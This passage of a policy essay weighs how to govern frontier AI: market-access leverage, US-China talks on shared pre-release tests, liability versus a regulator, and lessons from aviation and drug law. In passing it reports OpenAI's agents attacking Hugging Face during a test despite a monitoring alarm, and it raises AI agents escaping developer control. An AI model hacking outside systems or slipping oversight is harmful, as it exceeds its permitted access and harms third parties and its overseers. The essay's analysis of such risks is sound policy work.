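Whether a developer complies depends on how much the market is worth to it. Suppose meeting the standard costs $1 billion a year in tests, safeguards and delays. A developer that earns $4 billion a year in profit from a large market will comply, but it will leave a small country where it earns $200 million. If ten such countries adopted the same standard and accepted one another's test results, the developer would earn $2 billion from them together and would have a reason to comply. A coalition could therefore enforce its rules through its members' markets, even if it could not fine anyone itself.

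Companies sometimes apply a large market's rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It may be weaker for AI safeguards, since a developer can cheaply turn on a filter for users in one country and leave it off elsewhere. A rule on what data a developer uses in training is harder to confine to one market, because retraining a frontier model is expensive.

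Two AI developers responded differently to Italy's privacy regulator. In 2023 the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information and age checks. In January 2025 the regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but people in Italy could still download its published models.

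Excluding a model from a market also hurts the country that does it. If its hospitals and banks cannot use the best models to find flaws in their software, they will be easier targets for attackers abroad who can. Agents running on the excluded model can also still attack computers in that country.

A market-access rule can cover more than the product on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Americans, and can block imports from a factory that refuses inspection. Regulators of a large market could similarly admit a developer's models only if inspectors could see how it tests unreleased ones. This would give the inspectors access that the developer's own government had not required, although that government might forbid it on security grounds.

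### Common tests without a common enforcer

The United States and China moved apart on international AI governance in 2025. At a summit in Paris in February, China signed a declaration that the United States refused to sign. In July, the month Li proposed WAICO, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September, a White House adviser told the UN that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

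In 2026 they began to cooperate directly.

| Meeting | Announced or expected | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue between the two governments; the United States also wanted a protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and other non-state groups | What the protocol would require |
| Washington, September | A continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report and how much to reveal |
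| Shenzhen, November | An exchange of best practices for testing models before release, and human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Whether the two sides would use the same tests, and how the military agreement would work |

Both governments confirmed the September agreement in almost the same terms (White House fact sheet in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026; Chinese announcement in Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

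The best evidence that common tests are possible is a November 10 speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a step toward a common test, but each country could learn about the other's methods and keep using its own.

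The military agreement is just as vague. Bessent said in one interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second description would exempt smaller strikes. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

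China has its own reasons to want agreement on testing. A specialist in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* explains that Beijing fears American companies will build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. The United States wants to keep criminals from getting such tools from any country's models. Neither government gains when a criminal group uses AI to attack a hospital, or when AI agents escape their developer's control.

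A common enforcer is much less likely. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent had said in May that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Xi's support for cooperation does not mean that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

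The United States and China could develop a common test without sharing their most sensitive information. Their experts would agree on which ability to measure and under what conditions, but each country would keep its own tasks secret. To compare the tasks, both would test the same openly published model. If the model scored 40% on the American tasks and 52% on the Chinese ones, they would know that their tests differed and could look for the reason. Each country would then test its own models and decide what to do about the results.

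In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the size of a blast. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments. The two countries then agreed on ways to check the limit, and the treaty took effect in 1990. No international body enforced it, so a country that caught the other cheating could only protest, retaliate or withdraw.

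AI testers would have a harder time checking the other country's results. American testers can examine models that Chinese companies publish, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with the closed models of the leading American companies. Neither side can examine the other's secret models. A government could test a weaker version of a model and report that the model had passed, or it could keep the model's existence secret.

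Shared tests would help most with dangers that both governments want to prevent at home. If both accepted that a certain score meant a model could help criminals shut down a power grid, each could restrict such models under its own law, knowing that the other was using the same measure. The tests would do less to slow a race for military advantage, because each government would have a reason to hide its best results and could not be sure that the other had stopped. The most useful next step would be for both governments to test the same published model and exchange scores, which would not require an inspector or a treaty.

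## Which question has to be settled first

Even if the United States and China accepted the same test, each government would still need legal power to act on a bad score. Tests, legal responsibility and a regulator also depend on one another within a single country, but few of these dependencies are strict, so lawmakers can begin without having all three in place.

### How the answers depend on one another

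| What depends on what | How strict the link is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A binding standard depends on an authority | Strict | Without one, a developer can ignore the standard or leave the body that wrote it |
| A numerical limit depends on a test | Strict | Nobody can enforce a limit of 50 without an agreed way to produce the score |
| Damages depend on harm | Strict | A court can order a company to change its conduct earlier, but it compensates only losses |
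| An emergency order depends on a finished test | Helpful | Logs or an accident may be enough evidence |
| A negligence verdict depends on a standard | Helpful | Judges and juries can decide what was reasonable without one, though less predictably |
| A good test depends on an authority | Helpful | Developers sometimes give testers access voluntarily, but on their own terms |

The Trump administration froze Anthropic's models in June without an established procedure, let alone a threshold. This is a poor way to regulate, but it shows that a government with legal power can act before anyone has agreed on a test.

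A regulator needs enough evidence to survive a court challenge, and the statute determines how much is enough. In 1989, after ten years of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The law allowed the agency to ban a dangerous substance but made that power very hard to use.

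Courts can also assign responsibility without a technical standard. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling in June that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued that users could check the answers, but the court treated the summaries as the company's own statements and did not need a benchmark for how accurate they should be. A case about hacking agents is harder, because a court may have to decide which safeguards a careful developer would have used.

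### Tests, authority or disclosure first

The best reason to develop tests first is that a bad rule can be hard to remove. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that voluntary trials give lawmakers evidence that a practice works before they make it compulsory. He cites US environmental reviews as a warning, because some take more than four or five years and delay the clean energy projects that environmentalists want. Hassabis's plan follows this order, starting with voluntary reviews and making them compulsory later. But somebody has to decide when the tests are good enough, and developers that oppose compulsory reviews could delay them by continuing to find flaws in the tests.

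Putting authority first, as Amodei's proposed agency would, would let a regulator demand the records and models that testers need. Developers would also have a stronger reason to pay for better tests if they could not release a model without convincing evidence.

Suppose testers need three years to develop a reliable test with voluntary access, or two with compulsory access, and Congress needs two years to create and staff a regulator. If Congress waits for the test, an enforceable limit takes five years. If it starts now while voluntary research continues, the test is two-thirds finished when the regulator opens. With compulsory access, the last third takes eight months, so the limit arrives after two years and eight months. These numbers are invented, but doing both jobs at once saves time. The drawback is that for eight months the regulator has power without a finished test, and might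 block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

The argument for requiring disclosure first, as in California's "trust but verify" approach, is that lawmakers do not yet know enough to choose good limits. Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents costs developers little, and legislators can easily change a reporting rule that proves useless. But disclosure cannot stop a dangerous model, and legislators who want to set limits after reading the reports still have to pass a second law.

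### The argument over liability in September 2026

Supporters of putting liability first want to rely on courts, which already exist. A lawsuit can also cover a danger that no regulator thought to list, so a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for such dangers itself.

This argument gained attention after Amodei called for slower AI development and an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to the waiver and to any approval process that would supersede product liability. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic".

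On September 16 Sacks shared an interview with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and a small investor in Anthropic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, responded the next day in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He agreed with Lonsdale that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objected that Lonsdale and Sacks were using liability as an argument against regulation. He said aviation has both and needs both.

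The same day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, ridiculed AI chief executives for seeking an antitrust exemption after warning about their own bots, and proposed to "make them liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". Marcus agreed with him too. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that the car, aircraft, drug and financial industries all have government standards, verification, incident investigations and liability.

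Hawley and Marcus had debated the same question at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley said that the companies an agency regulates usually end up controlling it, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress. Both had a point about delay. More than three years later, Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law, and the lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in have not produced a reported ruling.

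Lonsdale also objects to regulation by warning of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", as quoted in Brock's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (2026). In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout makes the related point that AI companies have asked for antitrust immunity, a regulator of their own and preemption of state laws, all of which would separate AI from existing law. These arguments are good reasons to preserve lawsuits when creating a regulator, but they do not show that lawsuits can replace one.

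In *The Real AI Fear*, Wall Street Journal columnist Andy Kessler (2026) offers a more practical argument that liability works better than regulation. He points out that BMW and Mercedes won German approval in 2024 for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road. Both companies paused their rollouts this year, citing costs, but Kessler is convinced that they feared paying for crashes. If he is right, liability made the companies more cautious than the regulator required. But the example also depends on a standard that has no equivalent for AI agents. Engineers have defined levels of automated driving, which help a court decide whether the driver or the car was in charge.

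The new liability bills have the same gap. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would amend the main federal hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) explains that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Frontier developers already measure their models' hacking skills, so plaintiffs could often prove that a developer knew or should have known. The dispute in court would be over which precautions count as reasonable, and an agreed test would help most there.

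The bill would fix a weakness in existing law. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he considered ordinary tort law flexible enough to cover new technology, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Kevin Frazier, another legal scholar, thinks AI norms are too new for tort law and doubts that judges have the necessary expertise. A reply published by LawAI argues that Frazier understates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability.

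Some leading advocates of liability in Congress want it in addition to regulation. Hawley also has a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would require the Department of Energy to set up a program to test advanced AI. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, has proposed a separate CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Europe is also adding strict product liability for software while keeping the AI Act.

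### How governments made flying safer

The histories of aviation and medicines show what governments did when they faced similar choices with less knowledge than they wanted.

| Step | What governments agreed | What nobody knew yet | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | The Commerce Department would license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents | How to take off and land by instruments alone | Frequent crashes, and an industry that wanted federal rules to win public trust |
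| Warsaw Convention, 1929 | Airlines would compensate passengers injured on international flights, up to a limit, unless they proved they had taken all necessary measures | How often airliners would crash and what insurance would cost | Conflicting national laws, and fear that one crash could ruin a young airline |
| Chicago Convention, 1944 | Countries would develop common safety standards and recognize one another's certificates if these met them | How the cabins of pressurized jets would age | The wartime growth of long-distance flying |

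Congress gave the Commerce Department authority over aviation 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but well before engineers understood how planes failed. In 1931 a wooden wing broke off a Fokker airliner over Kansas, killing all eight people on board, including the football coach Knute Rockne. The department temporarily grounded planes of that type and ordered closer inspections. Investigators were able to use each accident to improve the standards because the law had already authorized their work.

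American passengers could already sue airlines under ordinary tort law before the Warsaw Convention of 1929. The convention made it easier to win a case over an international flight, which had been hard because a passenger's family rarely knew what had gone wrong in the air. In return, it capped most claims at 125,000 gold francs, about $8,300 by the mid-1930s. The cap protected a fragile industry but lasted too long. Airlines serving the United States did not agree to raise it to $75,000 until 1966, after the American government threatened to leave the convention. If an AI law capped damages to help today's developers, that cap could also last too long.

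The Chicago Convention set up a permanent body to write international standards but left countries to enforce them. The common system started without one of the two most powerful countries, the Soviet Union, which stayed out until 1970. Countries also made the agreement before engineers understood jets. In 1954 two British Comet airliners broke up in flight, killing 56 people. Britain withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness before investigators found the right test, which was to pressurize a fuselage in a water tank until it cracked.

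### How the United States came to approve medicines

| Step | What Congress required | What nobody knew yet | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | Honest labels, which had to name certain dangerous ingredients such as opium | Whether many medicines were safe or worked, since sellers did not have to test them | Journalists' reports on fraudulent medicines and filthy meat plants |
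| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Evidence of safety before a company could sell a new drug | Which animal tests best predicted harm to people | A liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people |
| Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 1962 | Proof that a drug worked, and the government's approval before sale | Exactly what counted as an adequate trial | Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects |

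The 1906 law put disclosure first and left a large gap. In 1937 the Massengill company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical, without testing whether the mixture was safe. Many of the people it killed were children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which meant it should have contained alcohol. The company's owner denied responsibility and said he could not have foreseen the result.

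Victims could already sue a careless drug company in 1937, but neither the threat of a lawsuit nor the labeling law had made Massengill test its product. Congress had been considering a bill to replace the 1906 law since 1933, and it passed a version within a year of the deaths.

The new law let a company sell a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, at first without knowing that the drug could harm a fetus. Thalidomide eventually caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Her authority to demand evidence protected most Americans from a danger that no required test was designed to detect.

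The 1938 law did not protect all Americans from thalidomide, because it exempted experimental use. While Kelsey held up the application, the manufacturer sent the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients as part of what the company called a trial. The FDA later identified 17 affected births in the United States. Congress extended the agency's control to drug trials in 1962. An AI law that covers only public releases would repeat the earlier mistake, because it would not cover incidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

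The 1962 law gave the FDA authority to require "adequate and well-controlled" studies, but the agency did not define the phrase in detail until 1970. It also reviewed drugs introduced since 1938, and by 1984 it had found about 30% of some 3,400 products ineffective.

This authority also had a drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but others might have saved lives. A regulator gets more blame for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a good one, so it may become too cautious. An AI regulator would face the same pressure. Having its orders expire unless it renews them would help counter this.

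### Where AI differs

Both histories support giving a regulator authority first and developing tests under that authority, but they can mislead. People remember aviation and medicines because regulation eventually worked there, while the asbestos ban shows that a regulator with authority can still fail. AI also differs from planes and drugs in three ways that matter to this question.

AI changes much faster than drug and aviation law did. Twenty-four years separated the second and third drug laws, and aviation took 18 years to get from federal licensing to the Chicago Convention. AI developers release several generations of models in three years. A statute should therefore leave the details of testing to a body that can revise them within months. This speed also weakens the case for waiting, because a test that is good enough today may be obsolete by the time Congress acts on it.

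There are also very few frontier developers. The FDA had to deal with many drug companies, but a small AI agency could place staff inside every leading American laboratory. This makes authority easier to set up than the older examples suggest. But having so few developers also means that each has a lot of political influence, and that courts will decide too few cases to build up detailed rules quickly.

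The most worrying difference is that a catastrophe may come before any smaller accident has taught people how to prevent it. Wildeford points out that a 1911 dam collapse that killed 78 people in Pennsylvania led to the state's first dam safety law. If an AI system did irreversible damage worldwide, people might have no chance to write a better law afterwards. This is a serious problem for liability and disclosure, which both rely heavily on learning from past events.

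But AI has already produced some smaller warnings, including the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died, and Congress has not passed a law in response. The drug laws followed deaths and birth defects. Legislators may act only after a terrible accident, and for AI that could be too late.

### What to settle first

The Hugging Face attack provides limited evidence about the four orders. By June 2026, California's laws on safety plans and AI liability were in force, and OpenAI's own monitoring had produced an alarm. Disclosure, liability and some useful measurements were therefore in place, yet the staff on call let the test continue. The laws were only months old and courts had not shown how they would apply them, so stronger versions might have worked better, but nobody outside the company had the authority to stop the test.

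Legislators should first decide who can demand evidence from a developer and order a short pause. Better science can improve every other part of the system, but it cannot give anyone those powers. The regulator would also need to receive alarms quickly, since an authority that learned of the June alarm in August could not have helped.

Congress can do this without deciding how much risk is acceptable or whether developers should face strict liability. Courts can keep hearing cases while the regulator gets started, as they did in aviation, and California and New York can keep collecting reports. Congress could withhold the power to impose a long ban until the regulator has published a test method and a second laboratory has reproduced its results. It should make an exception for emergencies when waiting for the second laboratory would be dangerous.
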